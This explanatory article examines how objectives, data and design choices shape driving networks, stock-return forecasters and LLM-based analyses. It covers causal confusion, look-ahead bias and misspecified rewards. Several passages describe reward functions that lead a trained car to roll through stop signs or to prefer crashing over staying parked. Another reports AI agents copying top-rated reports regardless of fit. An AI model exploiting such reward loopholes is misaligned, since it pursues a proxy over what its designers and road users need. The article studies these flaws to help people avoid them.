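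Suppose engineers have 200 clips of cars at a stop sign with a clear view. In 199 the car rolls through at 4 mph, and in one it stops. If the network can't distinguish the scenes, it minimizes squared error by predicting the average speed, 3.98 mph. Giving the one full stop as much weight as the other 199 clips combined lowers the prediction only to 2 mph, a speed no driver in the data chose. To get a car that stops, the engineers have to throw out the rolling clips and find more full stops. At one in 200, finding 10,000 full stops means searching about two million approaches to stop signs.

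Musk said on the livestream that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. The aim came from the regulators, not from the recorded drivers or the engineers, and Tesla's staff had to make the system behave differently from nearly all of those drivers.

FSD still handled stop signs imperfectly in 2025, when Tesla tested it on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla reports that the safety driver had to intervene in 191 of 2,707 encounters with stop signs, a pass rate of 92.94%. This was the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of encounter, and the rate for intersections was 99.22%. None of the failures was safety-critical. The results do not separate rolling stops from other failures, such as missing a sign altogether, so they do not prove that human habits caused the failures.

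Tesla has asked regulators for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the speed limit it detects in some cases to match surrounding traffic. Tesla argues that matching traffic corrects for limits the system has misread. As evidence, it took 708 European driving samples in which the car was above the detected limit. In the 680 samples left after excluding low speeds, the car exceeded the median speed of surrounding traffic only 12 times and never exceeded the speed of the fastest vehicle. However, this compares the car only with other drivers, so it cannot show how often the traffic as a whole was breaking the law, which is what worries the Swedish Transport Administration.

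### Copying the wrong cue

Even a perfect set of clips shows only what drivers did, and the network has to infer what they were responding to. De Haan and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with two identical networks that learn from the same recordings. One receives the view through the windscreen with the dashboard visible, the other with the dashboard hidden. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the light will not brake for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification; most later researchers call it causal confusion.

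They tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they added a small symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous action, then trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without it. The networks that saw the symbol either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the networks with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played.

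For driving, de Haan and colleagues pointed to an experiment by other researchers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. On recorded data, a network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error score than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). When the two networks drove, the extra information made the driving worse, as it had in the games. The network that received the path covered 46% less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and the experiment was not designed to find out which cues the networks used.

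The researchers proposed training one network with different inputs hidden, then finding out which inputs it should use. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 10 inputs give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion, although their method searches these efficiently. To choose between combinations, researchers can either ask an expert or let the network drive and score the result. Scoring requires a reward, so somebody still has to write down what good driving is.

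Later researchers looked for remedies that need less help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that repeat the driver's previous action. Its method can work from recordings alone because it targets one known false cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) masks misleading inputs without an expert or a reward, but tests this on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, which are much easier than driving in traffic. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look during a task to guide what the network relies on, and still describes causal confusion as a common problem in training neural networks.

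Tesla has the problem on a larger scale. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of camera video and other data amount to about two billion tokens (small units of input), from which the network must produce two numbers, for steering and acceleration. He does not want shaking tree branches to make it brake. Tesla's main answer is more varied data. This should work for the branches, because the fleet can supply plenty of clips in which branches shook and nobody braked. It would not work for the dashboard light, because the light comes on in every clip in which a human brakes. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that pure imitation produces brittle results, so a huge stock of observed driving is unlikely to put Tesla far ahead.

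Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a network trained only on drivers' data can look "amazing" on recordings and still drive poorly. Tesla and its competitors therefore no longer rely on imitation alone.

### Adding rewards and checks

Companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They do this in simulators because trial and error on public roads would be dangerous. Tesla has trained a second network to generate the video that the car's eight cameras would record after each action, so that the driving network can practise in simulation. Elluswamy said in February that Tesla gives rewards or penalties there for events such as collisions, and that either a model or an explicit collision check can supply them.

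A car trained with a penalty for collisions may still learn to break the law. Suppose a simulated car loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision. At a stop sign, a full stop takes 2 seconds longer than rolling through, and rolling through causes a collision once in every 1,000 approaches. The car then loses an average of 1 point by rolling through and 2 by stopping, so training pushes it towards rolling through. Engineers who want full stops have to add a penalty of more than 1 point for failing to stop, and they choose that penalty just as they choose the weight on crossing a line.

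Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has gone further in replacing human examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected systems: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. The Driver learns in the Simulator from rewards and penalties. The Critic flags poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the Driver on them, and checks the result in the Simulator. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more mileage from driverless trips.

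The Waymo Driver increasingly learns from its own trips, which the Critic judges, so the people who design the Critic choose many of the Driver's aims. Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has tuned the Critic to catch problems ranging from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A good Critic does not remove that risk, because Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model. If that model fails to recognise a hazard, all three could miss it.

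Waymo also has a separate software layer in the car that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this approach by arguing that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. This is a good reason to have an independent check. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says that it uses reinforcement learning, so even if engineers write the limits themselves, the judgement that a path is about to break one may still depend on training.

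### Finding and correcting a fault

Suppose an engineer learns that a car is rolling through stop signs. What she can examine and change depends on the design.

| Design | What she can examine | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and costs | The rule or weight that let the car roll | That rule or weight |
| Imitation only | The clips of stop signs, and test drives | The choice and weighting of clips, followed by retraining |
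| Imitation with reinforcement learning | The clips, the rewards and the simulated drives | The penalty for not stopping, followed by retraining |
| Trained driver with a separate check | Each proposed path and the limit it broke | The limit, although the driver may go on proposing rolling stops |

Retraining can also alter behaviour unrelated to stop signs. Elluswamy argued in June that a large enough network can learn from all the data at once and so avoid the "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one fault causes another. But the former labelers who spoke to Reuters said that in the period before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. One said that the distance between drivers' interventions went "up and down like the stock market". Tesla's newer networks may be steadier. To catch old faults that return, Tesla tests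 the new network in simulations of past incidents, such as a night-time drive that passed too close to a pedestrian with a dog.

Raising a weight in a modular planner also has side effects, as in the example of the fallen branch, but an engineer can look up which calculations use that weight. She cannot identify the parameters that make a neural network roll through stop signs.

An engineer can still find out something about what the network detected. NHTSA has asked Tesla about cars that drove straight on from turn-only lanes. Human drivers do this too, so nobody can tell from the car's driving alone whether the network learned this from human driving or misread the arrow. Tesla can have the same network produce other outputs, such as the positions of objects, the traffic lights or a description in words, and look for the error there. If the network detected the arrow correctly, the problem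 is probably in the clips of human driving used to train it.

Tesla's design lets engineers leave out these extra outputs when the car is driving. Waymo makes its network produce a list of objects and a layout of the road while the car is driving, partly so that the safety layer has something definite to check.

Nvidia, the chip company, has tried a third approach with a driving model called Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that one part of the model writes a short account of the causes of its next decision, and a second part uses that account and the camera images to produce a path. Both parts learn by imitation, the first by reproducing reference explanations and the second by turning random noise into the recorded path. An engineer can read why the car supposedly stopped, but a network can learn to write a sensible explanation and still take an action that does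 not follow from it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes further training, with reinforcement learning, to improve the reasoning and make the output match it, which again requires someone to decide what counts as a good explanation.

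## Which choices decide what an investment model forecasts?

Tesla can get more clips of cars coming to a full stop by waiting for its cars to record them, but the developers of a return forecaster can't get more history. Data on American shares from January 1957 to December 2021 cover only 780 months, and most of a share's movement in any one month comes from news that nobody could have predicted. Patterns that once made money may also fade as investors trade on them, as Li, Rossi and colleagues note in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (2025). Developers can therefore seldom tell from the data which design is best, and have to use their judgement.

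The people who build an investment model choose a target variable, a loss function, the input signals, the shares and years to train on, and an algorithm. Someone must also choose the rule that turns the forecasts into trades.

### Which return to predict

The return a model learns from for a given month depends on the target its developers choose. Suppose a share gains 3% in a month when the market gains 4% and cash earns 0.3%. The share's return is 2.7% in excess of cash, but −1% relative to the market. Developers can also adjust for the share's beta, a measure of how strongly it usually moves with the market. If beta is 0.5, the share would be expected to beat cash by 1.85 points, half the market's 3.7-point lead over cash. It beat cash by 2.7 points, so its beta-adjusted return is 0.85%.

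In *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) compared all three targets. They recommend forecasting the return relative to the market to find the shares that will gain most, and the beta-adjusted return for investors who want a high return for the market risk they take.

Subtracting the market's return rather than the return on cash affects what a model learns, even though it shifts every share's figure in a given month by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The model trains on hundreds of months at once, so if the market's swings stay in the target, training also adjusts the parameters to fit those swings, which signals about individual companies can hardly explain.

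Developers also decide whether to predict a number or a category, such as "will beat most other shares", and how far ahead to look. Li and colleagues predicted returns over a year, partly because their signals came from annual accounts and partly because monthly forecasts would have needed more computing.

### How the loss decides the answer

Even when everyone agrees about a share's prospects, the loss function can change the forecast. Suppose a share has a 90% chance of gaining 1% next month and a 10% chance of losing 12%. The table gives the average loss for three forecasts under three loss functions. The lowest number in each column marks the best forecast under that loss function.

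| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | 5% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12% | 152.1 | 11.7 | 0.59 |
| −0.3% | 15.2 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| +1% | 16.9 | 1.3 | 1.24 |

With squared error, the average loss for a forecast x is 0.9(1 − x)² + 0.1(−12 − x)². The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, at x = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−12) = −0.3. This is the mean of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

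With absolute error, raising the forecast slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and away from every outcome below it by the same amount. This lowers the average loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast. The best forecast is therefore the median, which has at most half of the probability on either side. Here 90% of the probability lies at +1%, so the median is +1%.

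A quantile loss weights forecasts that are too high differently from forecasts that are too low. At the 5% level, each percentage point by which the forecast is too high adds 0.95 to the loss, and each point by which it is too low adds 0.05. Raising the forecast from −12% would add 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to the average loss for each point and subtract only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the best forecast is −12%. At the 15% level, raising it would add 0.085 and subtract 0.135, so the best forecast is +1%. A developer can therefore change the forecast from a 12% loss to a 1% gain by changing this one setting.

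A share that gains 1% in nine months out of ten and loses 12% in the other has a median monthly return of 1% and a mean of −0.3%. An investor who buys whatever has a positive forecast would buy this share if her model forecasts the median and sell it if the model forecasts the mean. If she buys, she will be right in nine months out of ten but lose almost 4% over the ten months. A quantile forecast would estimate how bad a bad month could be. None of the three forecasts is a mistake, but they suit different purposes.

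Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains the general result that the best forecast is the mean under squared error, the median under absolute error, and a quantile under a piecewise linear loss like the one above. To show the harm in ignoring this, he simulated an asset with a highly volatile daily value and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew how the simulation worked and always forecast the true mean, while an optimist forecast 5 every day and a pessimist 0.05.

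Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist beat her on absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97. When Gneiting measured errors as a percentage of the outcome, the pessimist won easily, and when he measured them relative to the forecast, the optimist won. The statistician lost on these three measures because she reported the mean, which was not the best forecast under any of them. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86, lower than all three.

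Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either tell the forecaster the loss function beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Businesses have reason to follow this advice. In a 2007 survey he cites, 44% of respondents judged their forecasts by percentage error, the measure on which the pessimist did best, and only 9% used squared error.

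Written objectives often mislead by leaving out something that people care about. Many financial firms want to know their conditional value-at-risk, which is the average result in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Gneiting explains that some quantities, including this one, are not the best forecast under any loss function. A quantile is a poor substitute. Suppose our share instead has a 7% chance of losing 12% and a 3% chance of losing 40%, with the same 90% chance of gaining 1%. Its 5% quantile is still −12%, but the average over the worst 5% of cases has fallen from −12% to −28.8%. A model trained on the quantile loss will give the same forecast for this share as for the original.

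### Signals, shares and years

Chen and colleagues gave their models 207 signals that earlier research had linked to returns. They replaced each signal's value with the share's rank on that signal that month, scaled from −1 to 1, and filled gaps with 0. A model trained on ranks can learn that one company's profits grew faster than another's, but not by how much. Filling gaps with 0 also treats a company with a missing figure as average, even if the company had a reason for not reporting it.

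The choice of shares limits what a forecasting model can be used for. Chen and colleagues left out companies whose size would put them in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange, leaving an average of 2,093 shares a month. Li and colleagues left out financial companies and any share priced below $1, so their results don't show how well the method would work for banks.

Developers can train a model on an expanding window, which keeps all past data as new data come in, or a rolling window, which drops the oldest. A rolling window should work better if markets change so much that old data are misleading. Li and colleagues found that it did slightly worse in American data. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, a summary with long extracts from Chen and colleagues' paper, reports that models trained on expanding windows earned 0.20 percentage points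 more a month than those trained on rolling windows. But the two studies cover many of the same shares and years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The algorithm determines the kinds of pattern a model can learn. Li and colleagues mainly used boosted regression trees. A regression tree divides the training examples in two with a question, such as whether a company's debt ranks above 0.3, and then divides each group again. The researchers fitted the tree to minimize squared error, so its forecast for a share is the average past return of the group the share falls into. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

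The researchers decided how the computer would pick the questions in each tree. They tried different numbers of trees and different learning rates, which control how much each tree counts, and kept the settings that did best on 12 years of data set aside for this comparison.

### From forecasts to trades

Researchers usually test a model that forecasts returns with a hypothetical long-short portfolio. They rank the shares by forecast return, buy the top tenth and short the bottom tenth, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

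This rule uses only the order of the forecasts. In a month when most shares had lower forecasts, an investor following it would buy our share despite its mean forecast of −0.3%, while an investor who buys only on positive forecasts would not.

Researchers then have to divide the money among the chosen shares. Li and colleagues tried investing the same amount in every company and investing in proportion to each company's market value. With the same forecasts, the equal split earned 0.95% a month and the proportional split earned 0.40%. The difference comes largely from small companies, for which the forecasts worked much better. A big pension fund could not put much money into those companies without driving up their prices, so the lower figure is closer to what it might have earned.

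A high return may reflect high risk, so researchers also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much returns vary. For a long-short portfolio, they usually don't subtract the return on cash, because selling the borrowed shares pays for the purchases. If monthly returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 4%, the monthly ratio is 0.25, and multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of 0.87. In Li and colleagues' test, the annual ratio was 1.02 with equal amounts invested in each stock and 0.30 with amounts in proportion to each stock's value.

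Trading costs can change which model performs better. Li and colleagues also trained a model on past returns instead of company accounts. Its equal-weighted portfolio earned 1.38% a month before costs, more than the one based on accounts. After they subtracted estimated trading costs, the strategies based on accounts still made a profit, while those based on past returns consistently lost money.

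### 1,056 versions of one forecaster

To find out how much such choices matter together, Chen and colleagues built a model for every combination of seven of them. They used 11 algorithms and the three targets described above. The other five choices had two options each:

- predicting a number or a category
- using a signal in the years before anyone published it, or only afterwards
- keeping all the signals or a selection
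- an expanding or a rolling training window
- training with or without the smallest companies.

Together, these choices produce 11 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,056 models. The researchers tested each on American shares from 1987 to 2021, buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth each month, weighting the shares by market value.

Across the designs, the average monthly return ranged from 0.13% to 1.98%, and the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.08 to 1.82. According to Quantpedia's extracts, $1 invested in 1987 would have become $0.94 by 2021 with the worst design and $2,652 with the best. Each of the seven choices had appeared in published research, so a competent developer could have defended nearly any of these models.

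The two extremes exaggerate the effect of design, because some of the 1,056 models will have been lucky or unlucky. Chen and colleagues get a better measure by comparing the spread of returns across designs, which they call the non-standard error, with the ordinary standard error, which reflects the limited number of months in the data. The non-standard error was 1.59 times as large. So for a typical model in the study, the choice of design created more uncertainty than the limited data did, although financial studies usually report only the standard error.

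The returns are also hypothetical and ignore trading costs, as Robeco's *Better by design* notes in a footnote. Robeco, the asset manager where Hanauer works, has a commercial interest in the finding that design matters, since its article argues that building these models takes the kind of experience Robeco has. But Lalwani and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*, independently tested 1,152 strategies and also found that the non-standard error was often larger than the standard error.

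In 1987 nobody knew which of the 1,056 designs would turn $1 into $2,652. All of the designs did worse in recent years, particularly after 2004. A firm that tries hundreds of designs on past data and sells the best one will nearly always have an impressive chart. If it tried 100 worthless and unrelated designs, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance of at least one looking good would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

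### Signals chosen with hindsight

In Quantpedia's summary, the single choice with the largest effect is when a model may use a signal. CXO Advisory's *Machine Learning Model Design Choice Zoo?* (2024) describes this choice as whether to use signals from the period before their publication. Models that used only published signals earned 0.52 percentage points less per month.

Suppose a researcher discovers in 2005 that companies with a certain pattern in their accounts tend to have high returns. A model tested on 1990 can use the pattern without using future data, because the accounts were public that year. But the researcher found it in data that probably included the 1990s, and an investor in 1990 had no particular reason to pick it out of thousands of other patterns. The best of the 1,056 models used signals before researchers had discovered them, while the worst did not. Much of what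 $1 might have earned therefore depended on knowing which signals later research would favour.

Li and colleagues tested how far results depend on this kind of selection. They took 240 items from company accounts and transformed each in up to 76 ways, such as dividing it by another item or taking its change over time. They dropped combinations that were meaningless or redundant, which left 18,113 signals that nobody had chosen because of past success. They trained boosted trees on all of them, then used the same method on signals from published research.

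With all 18,113 signals, the equal-weighted portfolio earned 0.95% a month and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.02. With one collection of published signals, a version of the library from which Chen and colleagues took their 207, it earned 5.14% a month and had a ratio of 3.64. The researchers used the same kind of model in both tests, so better software cannot explain the gap.

Li and colleagues found that investors could have achieved part of the published results without hindsight. Each year, they ranked all the signals by how well each had worked up to then, bought on the top tenth and shorted on the bottom tenth. This simple, human-chosen rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60, compared with 1.02 for boosted trees, a more powerful algorithm that searched the same information without that guidance.

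The ranking method may also involve some hindsight. It follows a 2017 paper, and a referee suggested it to Li and colleagues. Investors in 1987 could have used it, but they may not have thought of it. Li and colleagues admit that these investors could not have run boosted trees on 18,113 signals with the computers of the time.

### One dataset, 164 teams

Chen and colleagues made all the choices themselves, so their study shows which choices developers could make, but not which ones they do make. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same six hypotheses and the same data, which covered 17 years of trading in a contract on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large European companies. The teams measured past trends rather than forecasting returns, but they faced similar decisions about what to measure, how often to sample the data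 and which extreme values to discard.

The first hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time. In this field, a market is efficient to the extent that its prices move unpredictably, which can be measured in several ways. The teams' median estimate was that efficiency fell by 1.1% a year. The middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, about twice the 3.4 points expected from ordinary sampling error. The teams agreed more on questions that left them fewer decisions, such as whether a market share had changed.

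Estimates varied less among teams whose results other people could reproduce more fully, and among teams whose papers reviewers rated more highly. The spread also shrank as teams saw comments on their work, but participants still underestimated how much their answers would differ. An investor who hires one team to build a forecaster sees only that team's answer, and the team may not realise how different another team's would have been.

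### Forecasts from language models

In all these studies, people selected the data to predict returns or study markets. Many investors and researchers now use large language models instead. AI companies train these models for general use, on vast amounts of text that nobody selected with share forecasts in mind.

A researcher typically gets a forecast by giving the model a news headline and asking whether it is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. She then buys shares in companies with good news and shorts those with bad news. She tests this method with a backtest, which applies it to past headlines as though their consequences were still unknown. But a model trained on text up to 2023 may have processed many articles about what happened after a headline from 2020. If its forecasts draw on those articles, they have look-ahead bias, and the backtest will overstate how well the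 model can forecast from new headlines.

On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its share price rose by about 318% during the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, whether the share had gone up or down. They gave it only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date, without the headline about the loan. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

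They turned this into a test. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the share went up or down, and allow it to answer "unknown". The probability of "up" plus the probability of "down" measures how strongly the model recalls the day, or seems to. They call this sum the lookahead propensity, or LAP. They then fit an equation to the actual returns:

return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + error

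If the model used only the headlines, its forecasts should be about equally accurate whether or not it recalls the day, and d should be close to zero. A clearly positive d means the forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger, which suggests that memory is improving them.

A one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. For forecasts of spending on buildings and equipment, based on transcripts of companies' calls with investors, the same increase in LAP strengthened the association between forecast and outcome by about 12%.

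The result may have another explanation, because models recall the days that made news and headlines may be more informative on those days anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 2024, after the model's training data ended in December 2023, and found no significant effect. But LAP was close to zero for nearly every date in 2024, so it could hardly have explained anything, which weakens this check. The sudden fall in LAP after the training data ended is better evidence that it measures memory. The test can give good reason to suspect that memory contributed to a backtest's profit, but it cannot show exactly how much.

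*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes four other tests, for a model that forecasts currencies. One compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model whose training data end later. If GPT-4o's advantage came from memory, it should be largest in the months that only GPT-4o's training data cover. Another test builds a portfolio purely from what the model has memorized about past currency returns and uses it as a benchmark. A forecast counts as reasoning only if it adds something to that portfolio.

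### Removing the future from the training data

According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers found that neither hiding the company's name nor telling the model to ignore later events reliably prevents it from recalling the outcome. Researchers can instead test a model only on dates after its training data end. This removes the bias but leaves a short test period, which starts again with every new model.

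In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose a more thorough remedy, which was to select the training text by date. They trained 12 small language models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned only from web pages a crawler had collected by its cutoff year. To forecast from 2020 headlines, they used the model whose text ended in 2019.

Yan and colleagues also had to keep later knowledge out of the second stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. Developers often use questions and answers that people or newer models have written, and these may contain later knowledge. The team had a newer model write them from each year's web pages, then kept only those made up of words from the page and common connecting words. A newer model also chose the pages, so some later judgement about what makes a good page could still have affected the training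 data.

The researchers tested the models on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. Without look-ahead, a daily long-short portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when they used the 2024 model for every year, which gave it text from after most of the headlines. Most of the apparent skill in this test therefore did not come from look-ahead. This is encouraging for people who want to forecast with language models, but a daily portfolio would have high trading costs. Models of this size also probably memorize less than Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters, so look-ahead bias could be greater in a large model.

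The dated models, however, have 1.3 billion parameters and score about 23% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Other models of similar size do about as badly. An investor may therefore have to choose between a capable model whose past record she can't trust and a weaker one whose record she can.

Look-ahead bias results from people's choices, even though hardly anyone wants it. Meta's developers chose the training text and cutoff date for a general-purpose model, and the researcher chose to test it on years covered by that text. Researchers may not have foreseen the bias in the first such backtests. Now that tests for it are public and easy to run, a firm that reports a backtest without one has, in effect, accepted the risk of bias.

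### When a language model builds the analysis

A firm can also have language models do the work of the 164 teams. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same instructions and the same ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The agents explored the data, wrote and ran their own code, and produced reports without human help, and they could not see one another's work. 100 agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

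When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by nearly 5% a year. Both answers can be correct because the fund's share price rose. The instructions did not say which measure to use, so the agents' choices decided whether the answer was growth or decline. The agents nearly all agreed on the width of the quoted bid-ask spread, which the instructions defined.

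Some of the agents' differences depended on which model they used. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price change helps to predict the next. Every Opus agent used the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. A firm that switches between these models to save money may therefore change its method of analysis without anyone deciding to.

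Written comments from other AI agents did not reduce the spread in the agents' answers, whereas human teams in Menkveld and colleagues' study cut theirs by 47% over four stages of feedback. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the agents' answers to several of the questions converged sharply, and 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao regard this as imitation, because the agents switched whether or not the new measure was better for the purpose. Whoever picks the example reports can therefore determine much of what the agents find.

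## How do written objectives come to reward the wrong thing?

The AI agents that studied SPY gave opposite answers about trading volume because their instructions did not say how to measure it. An objective function must specify exactly what to measure so that a computer can calculate it, but that quantity may not be the one its designers care about. A specification error is a mismatch between the task designers want done and the task that their objective, rules or data define. More training does not fix this error, because the system only gets better at the wrong task.

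*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and found such errors in nearly all of them.

### Four causes

Some errors come from a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they care about. One team in the survey trained a car for a racing game by rewarding speed along the track and penalising distance from the middle. A car near the middle seldom runs off the track, but the fastest line through a bend cuts across the track. The team reported that its cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle.

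Good proxies are hard to find, even for people watching for flawed ones. Knox and colleagues considered measuring a taxi's progress by the proportion of its route it has covered. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both would average 0.5 on this measure, but the researchers would certainly choose the second for their own commutes.

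An objective can also contain the right terms with the wrong relative weights. In the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, the car received 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. As with a planner's weights, someone could write this formula without believing that crashes hardly matter.

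Other objectives leave out a case. One reward function for crossing intersections gives 1 point for reaching the other side and subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision. A four-second crossing scores 0.8 whether the car drives smoothly or brakes violently and misses a cyclist by a few centimetres, because the formula has no term for comfort or near misses. The software in Uber's Arizona test car also left out a case.

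The last cause is trial and error. Designers write a reward function, train a car, watch it drive, change the weights and repeat until the driving looks right. Suppose they do this with cars that have trained for only a day and brake late. The designers raise the collision penalty until the cars brake in time, then train the final car for a month. After that much training, the car might have braked in time with the old penalty, and with the new one it may wait far too long at every junction. Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error for two purposes: tuning extra rewards that are only there to help the car learn, and correcting the reward function when designers learn something new about what they want from watching the car.

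### Eight checks on published rewards

The researchers collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in self-driving. They found 19 papers, published from 2017 to 2020. They arbitrarily chose 10 to study in depth, and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out.

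They then applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a problem, while failing one of the last three is a warning. The totals differ because some papers did not give enough information for every check.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for behaviour that should help, rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 used it, and arguably 2 more; none of the 8 studied in depth offered a guarantee that it was safe |
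| Order of preference | A higher total for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | More crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour in the trained car that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; 1 milder one, the racing car |
| Missing attributes | No term for an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
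| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the car behaves well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details of the task left out of the paper | 9 of 10 |

Designers use reward shaping because the outcome they care about, such as arriving safely, may come only at the end of a long drive. The 13 papers had bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, and one penalized using the turn signal. A penalty for changing lanes may produce steadier driving, but it also penalizes the car for moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

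Researchers have known of a safer kind of shaping since 1999. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the formula:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, and Φ scores how promising a situation is, for instance by how close the car is to its destination. The car moves from situation s to situation s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), a car that gains 10 points by approaching its destination loses the same 10 points if it moves away again, so driving in circles earns nothing. If the designers had given points for approaching without taking any away for leaving, the car could have kept collecting points forever by driving in circles.

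The judgement about missing attributes is the most subjective of the eight. Knox and colleagues listed what they thought a reward should cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car, and someone with a shorter list would have found fewer failures.

### When a crash beats staying parked

For the second check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total. With CARLA's reward and a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes earns 501 points, mostly for the 500 metres it drives first, while the parked car earns 0.

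The same function gives 1,003 points for arriving safely, so a car that could always arrive safely would score higher by doing so than by crashing. The error matters when a car must choose between taking a risk and not driving.

The third check measures how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose each kilometre earns 1 point and a crash loses 100. If we ignore discounting and any progress lost after the crash, a car that crashes once every x kilometres earns x − 100 points over that distance, while a parked car earns 0. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once per 100 km. Designers who want the car to stay parked unless it can average 500,000 km per crash need a penalty of 500,000 points.

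In general, the reward function is indifferent between staying parked and driving when:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

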